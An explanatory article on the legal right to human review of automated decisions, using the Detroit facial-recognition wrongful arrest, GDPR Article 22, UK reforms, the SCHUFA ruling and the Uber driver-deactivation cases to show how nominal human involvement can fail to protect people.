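# The right to human review of algorithmic outcomes, and how a human in the loop can fail to provide it

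## What is human review of an algorithm's output?

Human review of an algorithm's output means that a person looks at what software has produced about someone, such as a score, a match or a recommendation, and has the power to change what follows from it. Employers, banks, benefit offices and police forces all use such software. Many laws give the affected person a right to contest the decision, present their case and have somebody reconsider it. Most of those laws grant this right only when no human took a meaningful part in the decision. A person's protection can therefore depend on what an official did, or failed to do, between the software's output and the decision. Police use of facial recognition is a good example, because agencies have long told officers that a match is only a lead and that they have to investigate further.

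### From a shop camera to an arrest

On October 2, 2018, a man in a St. Louis Cardinals cap spent two minutes in a Shinola store in Detroit and left with five watches. The security footage never showed his face clearly. Five months later, a Detroit detective requested a face search using stills from the footage, and the city's crime intelligence unit passed the request to the Michigan State Police. An analyst there chose one still, cropped it and ran it against about 49 million images, including driver's license, state ID and arrest photos.

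King (2023) reconstructed the search in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*. King is a biometrics researcher hired by lawyers for the man police arrested, Robert Williams, a logistics planner from a Detroit suburb. Two matching programs each returned 243 candidates. One list had an expired license photo of Williams in ninth place but did not include his current license photo, which was in the same database. The other list had no photo of him, and a separate search in an FBI system returned no candidates.

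The analyst picked Williams out by eye. She rated the quality of the still as "poor" and could compare only five of the 13 facial features on her form without noting some obstruction. A supervisor received the still and the license photo at noon on March 11, 2019, and approved the match at 12:04. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification and did not amount to probable cause, the legal ground that US police need for an arrest. The crime intelligence unit forwarded the report to the detective without making its own comparison.

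The fullest account of what happened next is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), in which Williams's lawyers set out their allegations against the city. A new detective showed six photos, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who worked for Shinola. She had not been in the store, but she had watched the same footage as the police and knew that facial recognition had already produced a match. She compared the photos with a still that she had brought along and chose Williams. The detective then wrote in his warrant request that facial recognition "came back with a hit", a phrase that PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* also quotes from the police file. A sergeant from the timekeeping office signed the request. The county prosecutor's office and a magistrate approved it, though the detective had sent neither of them the video.

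Officers arrested Williams in his driveway on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody. On the second day, two investigators who had come to ask him about other thefts showed him the still. He held it up to his face and told them it was not him, and according to the complaint, they realized he was right. They had no authority to let him go, so he waited roughly eight more hours. Prosecutors dismissed the charge two weeks after the arrest.

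*Williams v. City of Detroit*, the ACLU case summary by his lawyers, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match. The city settled in June 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented US cases as of March 2026, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, from June 2026, reports more than a dozen.

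### Before the decision and after it

The analyst, her supervisor, the detective, the sergeant, the prosecutor's office and the magistrate all handled this match before the arrest, and each had some chance to stop it. Their work was human involvement, which is what a person does after an algorithm produces its output and before a decision takes effect. Human intervention is a person's review of the decision after it is made, at the affected person's request.

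The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns organizations not to confuse human involvement with human intervention. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), treats involvement as one of the facts that determine whether a decision counts as automated. Intervention is a safeguard that people can call on after an automated decision has gone against them. The ICO asks for much the same qualities in the human in both cases. That person needs the authority to change the outcome, enough training to understand the system's limits, and access to the data behind the result.

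Involvement and intervention differ in who controls the check and what the checker can know. Involvement is part of how an organization makes its decision. The organization picks the checker, chooses what the checker sees and sets the time available, and the person affected may not know that a check is happening. With intervention, the affected person starts the check and can bring facts that the organization never had. The ICO therefore expects a reviewer to weigh any new evidence the person offers, and it does not accept random spot checks as a substitute, since the affected person does not start them.

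The Williams case shows why new facts matter. At the time of the theft, Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit. A supervisor with two photographs and four minutes could not have known that, and neither could the best face examiner, because it isn't in the photographs. It was also what the case most needed, which was corroboration, meaning evidence for or against a match that does not depend on how alike two faces look. The contractor's choice from the six photos added no corroboration, because she, like the analyst, was comparing faces from the same footage.

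Strictly speaking, Williams never got human intervention. He had not requested a review, and the investigators had not come to conduct one. He was in no position to request one, because for most of his detention nobody would tell him what he had supposedly stolen. According to the complaint, he waived his right to remain silent to find out. A right to contest a decision is of little use without an explanation of it, which is presumably why the ICO lists information about the decision first among the safeguards.

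Intervention has a weakness too, because it comes late. By the time Williams held up the photo, he had spent a night on a concrete slab and his daughters had watched the police take him away. Only a check before the arrest could have spared him that, so even a good review afterwards does not make up for failing to check properly first.

### Deciding in name only

A solely automated decision is one that an organization takes without meaningful human involvement. The UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) uses roughly this wording in its rules for police, and other laws draw the line in similar places. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a factory where software predicts each worker's productivity and sets the pay for every shift, with nobody reviewing the figure. The regulator contrasts this with a human resources manager who gets an automatic flag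 about an employee's lateness, goes through the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning. The flag prompted the manager's review, but the decision is not solely automated because the manager made it.

In a nominal human decision, a person formally makes the decision but only confirms the algorithm's output. For example, a recruiter might click "reject" for every applicant with a low software score and never open the applications.

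One reason this happens is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is at hand. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of radiologists who read mammograms much less accurately when an AI system suggested a wrong classification. The supervisor concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process has in effect become automated, even if a person signs the decision.

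Automation bias affects a person's judgment, but a decision can also be nominal without it, because the official had no time, lacked the authority to disagree, or feared the blame if the machine turned out to be right. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a decision was nominal. The EDPS describes a risk-assessment tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to help decide which suspects to charge and which to send to a rehabilitation program. Officers had the final say and frequently followed the tool, which could mean that they had stopped thinking or that they had thought about it and agreed.

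The same goes for the four minutes in Michigan, which may well be enough to compare two photographs. It seems more significant that the supervisor received only those two. Without the other 485 candidates, the supervisor could not have noticed if somebody else looked more like the thief, or that Williams's newer photo was missing from the lists.

### How a face search works

Face search software measures how closely faces resemble each other, which does not establish who someone is. King describes the steps. The software starts with the probe image, the picture of the unknown person. It finds the face, resizes it and may try to sharpen it. Then it converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. To get useful templates, developers train a neural network on many photographs, adjusting it so that two pictures of the same person score as more similar and pictures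 of two different people as less similar.

The stored photographs, known as the gallery, already have templates. The program computes a similarity score between the new template and each one in the gallery. A score of 0.98 does not mean a 98 percent chance that the faces belong to one person, and the same score can mean different things in different vendors' products.

A poor probe image introduces errors early in this chain. King estimated that the face in the Shinola still measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that the risk of a false match rises significantly below about 35 pixels. When a face is smaller than the network's input size, the software enlarges it and estimates the added pixels from their neighbors, so the comparison relies partly on estimated data.

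The software's output depends on how the operator has set it up. One option is a threshold, a score below which the software reports nothing. A store camera that checks shoppers against a list of suspected thieves, for example, alerts staff only when a face scores high enough. The other option is a candidate list of fixed length, which ranks the most similar faces first and always contains names, however weak the resemblance. King concluded that Michigan's system produced this kind of list, with no threshold or one too low to matter. Even if the thief had been on the list, up to 242 of the 243 candidates would have been innocent of the theft, and if he was not in the database, all of them were.

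All of this describes a face search, or one-to-many comparison. One-to-one comparison uses the same kind of template and score, but it is used only to confirm that a person is who he or she claims to be, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate compares a traveler with a passport. False matches are much more likely in a search because one image is compared with many others. Suppose a threshold is so strict that only one in a million pairs of strangers would pass it. A thief who tried his own face on a stolen phone would almost certainly fail to unlock it, but in a search of 49 million photographs, we would expect about 49 wrong ones to pass. The traveler at the gate is also present and can show other papers, while Williams saw the result of the search in his case ten months after it was run, in an interrogation room on the day after his arrest.

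The software can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a match between images of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so whoever sets it chooses which error to make more often. The Federation of American Scientists describes a dispute over this choice. The ACLU ran Amazon's Rekognition software at its default threshold of 80 percent, and it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with people in arrest photos. Amazon replied that it recommended 99 percent for police work.

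Human review can help only with false positives, because reviewers never see a missed match. Where the software has no effective threshold, the people who check its results must reject nearly all the wrong faces, and the design of Michigan's system depended on their doing so.

A human reviewer's presence also has a legal effect. Under the ICO's hiring guidance, *Meaningful human involvement*, employers can build meaningful human involvement into a decision, in which case the rules on automated decisions no longer apply, or they can leave the decision to software and give people safeguards, including human intervention. This is fair if the human really decides. But an organization whose human reviewer decides in name only can claim the first option while providing neither meaningful involvement nor the safeguards.

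Detroit could have pointed to half a dozen people who passed the Williams match along. Courts are still dealing with similar cases. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a detective accused of relying on a face match alone, although department policy treats matches only as leads. A human made that arrest decision too, at least formally. These cases raise the question of whether a right to human review protects anyone when, on paper, a human has already decided.

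## What do laws let a person demand?

Neither Michigan nor the United States had a general law that let Robert Williams ask for a person to reconsider a face match, so he had to rely on the courts and on constitutional limits on arrest. Europe has had laws of that kind for almost 50 years. They began as a ban on letting machines decide about people, and the right to ask for a human developed within the exceptions to that ban, so people in Europe usually have the right only when a machine has decided alone.

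### From the French courts to the GDPR

France's data protection act of January 6, 1978 barred judges from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behavior, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The act also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

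In 1995 the EU extended the ban beyond the courts. Article 15 of its data protection directive covered any decision with legal or other significant effects that was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorized. A company that turned someone down under the contract exception had to protect that person's interests, for example by letting them give their point of view, but it did not have to provide a human reviewer.

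The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive on May 25, 2018. Its Article 22 kept the ban, added a third exception for people who consent, and gave people the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. The directive had worked through national laws, which could differ, but the GDPR applies directly in every member state.

### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects a person legally or in a "similarly significant" way. Rijo explains that canceling a contract or refusing a social benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. Article 22 therefore covers a loan refusal made solely by a bank's software, but not most targeted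 advertising.

The first paragraph of the article gives people a right "not to be subject to" such decisions. Some lawyers read this as a right that people have to invoke, so the bank may automate its refusals until somebody objects. Others read it as a prohibition, so the bank breaks the law by automating refusals unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that issued the main guidelines in 2017, chose the second reading. That reading protects people much better, since many applicants never find out that software turned them down.

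The second paragraph makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorizes, or that the person has explicitly consented to. The Working Party interpreted the contract exception narrowly, saying that automation is not necessary if the organization has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. A bank with plenty of loan officers could therefore struggle to use this exception.

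Under the third paragraph, an organization that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These minimum safeguards do not automatically extend to decisions that a law authorizes. For those decisions, the legislature must provide "suitable measures", which the article does not list. A benefits office could therefore in principle owe people less than a bank does, although its decisions may matter more to them.

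The fourth paragraph adds a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organizations can use such data in solely automated decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and they need suitable safeguards in both cases. Sensitive data also includes the face templates that facial recognition uses to identify people. A shop whose cameras automatically locked out anyone resembling a known thief would need a law permitting this, because suspected thieves are unlikely to consent. But shops usually have an employee act on the alert, so the first issue is whether the decision was solely automated.

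Under Article 22, the "controller", the organization responsible for the data, provides the human intervention, so the reviewer normally works for the body whose decision is in dispute. The article sets no test for when a challenge should succeed, and it does not suspend the decision during the review. Someone who loses the review can still complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

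### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on February 5, 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The ICO says the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026).

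Article 22A contains the definitions, and Article 22B keeps strict limits on the use of sensitive data. For other data, an organization no longer needs one of the three EU exceptions and can use the ordinary legal grounds for handling personal data. These include its own "legitimate interests", which is a flexible ground and does not require the person's agreement. Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

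Article 22C is what people get in exchange. For every significant decision that is solely automated, an organization has to have measures that

- give the person information about the decision,
- let the person make representations, which means putting their side and adding facts,
- let the person obtain human intervention, and
- let the person contest the decision.

As written, this list is better than the EU's because it now makes information about the particular decision a separate safeguard and also covers decisions that a law authorizes. But the British approach leaves more for the affected person to do. A prohibition requires an organization to justify automating before it starts, whereas a right of challenge usually lets it go ahead. A wrong decision then stands unless the person notices it, understands it and objects.

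The ICO's draft guidance of March 31, 2026 fills some gaps in the articles. The regulator wants the information to be about the person's own case, so an organization cannot simply repeat its privacy notice. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors it found. When it announces the decision, the organization should also explain how to challenge it, and its system should keep an audit trail of the key steps.

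The guidance is most specific about the reviewer, whom the ICO expects to have authority to change the outcome, to be suitably trained and to consider new evidence. The reviewer should also have the "original facts" that the system used, because someone who sees only a score can check little more than whether it was copied correctly. The organization should keep a record of how the review went. The ICO suggests that if reviewers regularly change decisions, the system itself may be faulty.

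Much of this list uses "should", but the ICO uses "must" for the review itself and for the deadline. An organization must act on a request without undue delay and within one month, though it can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. That seems reasonable for a loan, but it is very slow for somebody who has lost a night's work because an app locked their account, and it would not have helped a man held in a Detroit cell.

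The guidance does not seem to be final yet. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on May 29, but its November 13 report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Regulations that took effect on May 12 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on the same subject. The law firm Burges Salmon had expected the code before the end of the year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026).

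### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission also wants to relax the EU version. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its new version of Article 22 would drop the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and instead set out when an organization may make them. The three exceptions would stay, as would the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

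Under the Commission's wording, organizations may automate "only where" one of the exceptions applies, which still rules out everything else. If anything, this wording makes it clearer that people do not have to object first. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, was therefore only partly right when it objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban.

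The bigger change is to the contract exception. Automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Having plenty of loan officers would no longer stop the bank from using the exception. Its applicants could still ask for human review afterward, but they could no longer argue that a human should have decided in the first place.

The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have been more cautious. By March 2026, an early compromise text appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this on behalf of European digital rights groups. In June, the Council's draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restored the language of a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its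 explanatory recital, which guides interpretation, kept the Commission's point that an organization may automate a decision a human could make.

The governments did not adopt that draft in June. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council agreed its position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* focuses on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies. If the October position follows the June draft on Article 22, the Council and the Commission disagree on whether to call the rule a right but largely agree on loosening the contract exception.

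Neither text is law, so the 2016 wording of Article 22 still applies. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. EU leaders had wanted agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026.

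### When the police decide

Police work on crime falls under the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive is the counterpart to the GDPR's Article 22. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorizes the decision and provides safeguards. Unlike Article 22, it makes no exception for consent or contract, which makes sense because a suspect has little power to negotiate with the police.

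The safeguards are weaker than in the GDPR. Article 11 names only one, the right to obtain human intervention. The rights to express a view, get an explanation and challenge the decision appear in a recital, which is not binding on its own. The article also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or biometric data.

The UK's rules for police are in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the 2025 act also amended. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes them as similar to the general rules but leaves them to separate guidance, so its detailed advice on reviewers was not written for police forces. The police rules include the same four safeguards, but a force can withhold all four if it needs to for reasons such as protecting a criminal investigation or public security. It must then reconsider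 the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

The exemption is reasonable because police can't always warn a suspect that software has flagged them, since the suspect might run or destroy evidence. But the reconsideration then takes place without the suspect, who may be the only one who knows the decisive fact, as Williams was.

### Rules in other places

Other laws follow the European model to different degrees. Some also apply when a human took part in the decision.

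| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | Solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests | A review, and information about the criteria | In force since September 2020 |
| Quebec's private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | Decisions based exclusively on automated processing | Notice, the main reasons on request, and a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision | In force since September 2023 |
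| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Online platforms' decisions to remove content or suspend accounts, with or without automation | A free complaint to the platform, then an outside dispute body | Fully applicable since February 2024 |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Decisions about platform workers that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation, and a written reply to a request for review within two weeks | Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law |
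| Colorado's AI act of 2024 | Adverse decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing in which AI was a substantial factor | Correction of wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible | Start postponed to June 30, 2026 |

The original 2018 text of Brazil's law gave people a right to review by a natural person. The government removed those words before the law took effect, and when Congress tried to restore a human reviewer in 2019, the president vetoed the change. A company in Brazil can therefore answer a complaint about an algorithm by running another algorithm. This may catch a data error, but it is unlikely to help someone whose circumstances the software was not built to consider.

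The two EU laws on platforms let people demand the most. Under the Digital Services Act, a user whose post is removed doesn't have to prove that software removed it, and the platform cannot decide the complaint by automated means alone. The Platform Work Directive, which covers people such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers, applies even to decisions that an automated system only supports. It also requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive combines a check before the decision with a review after it, which Article 22 generally does not.

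Colorado's law is the least settled of the five. As passed in 2024, it would also have covered decisions in which a human took part. But in August 2025 state legislators delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026, to give themselves time to rewrite it, so the 2024 text may not reflect current law.

### Why give people this right?

The American law professor Danielle Citron made an early case for such protections in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Due process is the constitutional principle that the government must treat people fairly before it takes something important from them, normally by giving them notice and a hearing. Citron argued that automation was weakening both. Programmers who turned Colorado's benefit rules into code introduced more than 900 errors, and caseworkers applied the results as if they were the law. Applicants could not easily challenge these rules, which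 legislators had never passed and officials had not knowingly chosen.

Citron proposed mostly practical remedies. Agencies should keep audit trails that show which rules a system applied in each case, and they should train officials to recognize automation bias. Hearing officers who rely on a computer's output should explain in detail why they do. The ICO now asks UK organizations for similar measures, although its guidance also covers private companies and Citron was writing about government agencies.

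Human review can make decisions more accurate, because the person affected can supply facts the organization lacks. Most people would also think it unfair to lose a job or a home without being able to answer the case against them, even if the decision was correct.

The main objection to human review is cost, because reviews use up some of the labor that automation saves. How much they use depends on how many people ask for a review. Suppose a company makes a million automated decisions a year and each review takes half an hour. If 1 percent of people ask for one, the company needs about three full-time reviewers. If 20 percent do, it needs about 60, and it will be tempted to make the reviews shorter. Citron replied that the usual comparison between the cost of a hearing and what is at stake for one person undercounts the benefit. A software fault recurs in every similar case, so one successful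 challenge can lead to a correction for thousands of people.

Others object that individual challenges are the wrong remedy for a system that operates on this scale. People have to notice the error and find time to fight it, and those with the least money and confidence are probably the least likely to do so. Many American proposals have therefore favored audits and impact assessments, which examine the whole system. Audits can find patterns that no single applicant could see, but an audit showing that a system is right 99.9 percent of the time doesn't help the people in the other 0.1 percent. The GDPR contains both approaches, which work well together because auditors can use individual complaints to decide where to look.

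Legal scholars who favor a right to contest AI decisions have answered the point about scale by studying systems in which private companies already handle large numbers of disputes. The four models they compare differ in how closely the law prescribes the procedure and whether it gives the company a standard for deciding who is right.

Under US copyright law, a copyright owner can have online material taken down by sending the platform a notice. The user can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. The platform doesn't have to judge the dispute, which keeps the process cheap but also makes it easy to remove lawful material with a bad notice.

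The EU's "right to be forgotten" lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them. The law requires the search company to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information, but prescribes little of the procedure for doing so. Google and its competitors have had to develop most of the procedure themselves.

Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision but says little about how the organization should hear them or what would entitle them to win. A company can comply by having somebody look at the case again and reach the same conclusion, and the person affected may find it hard to show that the second review was inadequate.

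The fourth model is the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which governs disputed credit card charges. It sets a standard, by defining what counts as a billing error, and a procedure for resolving disputes. A customer has 60 days to report an error in writing, and the card company has to acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until it does, it cannot try to collect the disputed amount or report the customer as delinquent for not paying it. The company therefore loses something by delaying, whereas under Article 22 the person who complained bears most of the harm from waiting. A similar rule for face matches in shops would lift a customer's ban until somebody had properly checked the match.

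## Does the right still apply when a human makes the decision?

If a store employee looks into a face match and then decides to ban a shopper, the shopper has no right to human intervention under Article 22, even if the employee was wrong. The right is limited this way because legislators were worried about machines making decisions about people, and never meant to let everyone appeal every decision by a bank clerk or store manager. The right should still apply if the employee's check is only a token one.

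In practice, the organization is the first to judge whether its own check was a token one. If it concludes that its staff are meaningfully involved, it will not tell people they can ask for human intervention, and it may have nobody ready to intervene. The person affected usually sees only the result, and a rejection email looks the same whether somebody spent an hour on the application or half a second. Many people also would not think to ask. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a Dutch survey in which almost 40 percent of people were unaware of this right.

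Organizations also have an incentive to see their own checks as meaningful. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, an article from an office that helps London councils with new technology, describes the council officer who reviews an AI system's output as, in theory, both a safeguard against errors and "a bulwark against a system being considered fully automated". If the officer approves everything, the review catches no errors, but the council can still cite it to argue that the system isn't fully automated.

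Official figures may therefore understate how many decisions are automated. In 2024, 1 percent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making, as did 10 percent of the large ones. In a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO notes that many organizations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that many systems keep some human involvement. That inference depends on accurate labels, and when the ICO looked at hiring, it found that employers had often mislabeled their systems.

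### What makes involvement meaningful

The Article 29 Working Party wrote in its 2017 guidelines that an organization "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes this sentence at the start of its draft guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the 2017 guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result. The guidelines require oversight by somebody who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

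The UK Parliament has since put the idea into the statute. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's draft guidance explains what that means. A human should

- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome,
- be able to influence that outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to change it,
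- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects a person to review every decision, so if an employer checks only one rejection in ten, the other nine are automated. A clerk who only enters the data does not count as involved, and neither do the people who designed the system, because they finished their work before anyone applied. Organizations must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, since reviewers can find a complex profile difficult to explain or challenge.

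A review that happens only after a complaint comes too late to count as human involvement in the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides which customers to offer a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats the decision as solely automated.

The Dutch authority looks more closely at the reviewer's working conditions. Its draft, published for consultation in March 2025, also covers the EU directive on police data. The authority thinks a decision may still be solely automated if reviewers have no room to weigh facts that the algorithm ignored. For example, an algorithm might flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late, while a human could see that the worker had been at the dentist.

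The authority also looks at whether reviewers can use their powers in practice. In another of its examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to change anything in the system. Reviewers who must meet a daily quota, or who expect punishment for wrongly overruling the software, may be just as powerless.

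California uses a shorter test. Its privacy agency regulates technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as jobs, loans and housing, and businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply. A business falls outside the rules if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the agency dropped that part. Where the rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated process unless the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

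All four tests cover the reviewer's authority, competence and information. None sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of outputs that reviewers should reject, and the Dutch authority says that the right amount of time depends on the context. Leaving out these minimums is sensible, since an accurate system may rarely need overruling. But without them, an organization can meet most of the criteria on paper, with a job description that gives reviewers full authority and a course that trains them to use it. Someone has to examine how reviewers work to find out whether they use that authority.

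### Which step is the decision?

To apply the tests, we also have to know which step is the decision. The EU's Court of Justice had to work that out in SCHUFA (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. An applicant who had failed to get a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had reached that score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring works but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that only its customers make the decisions.

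The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation from the bank, which did not have one, but not from the agency, which did. The judges also confirmed the Working Party's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition.

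SCHUFA makes it much harder for companies to rely on a human at the end of the process, because a loan officer's signature does not change how the agency produced the score. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' sites.

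The court did not define "strongly". A bank that turns down nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, and a bank that weighs the score against income, savings and an interview probably does not, but many banks must fall in between. Treating the agency as the decision-maker also creates a practical problem, because SCHUFA can have a person recheck the score but cannot grant the loan.

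Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had already described several such difficulties in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on decisions that organizations make in stages. An early automated stage can rule out outcomes before a human is involved. Suppose software picks 50 out of 1,000 job applicants and a panel then carefully interviews all 50. The panel's choice is a human decision, but the software alone rejected the other 950. It is also unclear whether a stage's significance depends on what it could lead to or only on what it did lead to. If software flags people for a fraud investigation that clears most of them, has it made a significant decision about all of them, or only about those who lose their benefits? Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could find clear and consistent answers for many realistic systems.

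Another of their concerns was selective automation, in which a process has adequate human input in general but not for everyone who goes through it. The ICO found this when it gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about their hiring tools. Most said the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates for the next stage by hand. But the ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

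In the ICO's case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review all of them. The manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The candidates marked red therefore get a solely automated decision, even though the same manager makes a human decision about those marked green. The red candidates need a right to contest the decision, but they are probably the least likely to learn that they have it, because the employer thinks of the whole process as decision support. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely.

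The ICO responded by telling employers to review their hiring processes. Employers lose some of the time the software saves if a human properly considers every candidate, so those with thousands of applicants may prefer to provide the safeguards for automated decisions instead.

### Uber and its drivers

Ride-hailing drivers have brought some of the most important court cases on human involvement. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers from the UK and Portugal against Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber had closed several accounts over alleged fraud. It said that software had only flagged suspicious activity, that a team in Kraków, Poland, had then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

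The appeal court concluded that the human role in closing the drivers' accounts had been little more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the Kraków employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before closing their accounts. In the related cases, the court also applied Article 22 to software that assigned rides and set prices, and to the fraud scores that Ola gave its drivers.

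The court's approach to proof may matter most for other cases. It expected Uber to show that its employees had really decided, and did not accept a general description of the procedure as enough. The drivers could not know what happened in Kraków, so they would almost certainly have lost if they had needed to prove that the review was a formality.

The Dutch data protection authority had a simpler case against Uber, and announced a fine of €824,990,000 on August 21, 2026. It had started investigating after 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes the decision, which covers events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently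 deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

France's regulator, CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions were automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in making them. The Dutch authority therefore did not have to judge the quality of a human review, unlike the Amsterdam court.

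Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. Uber deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

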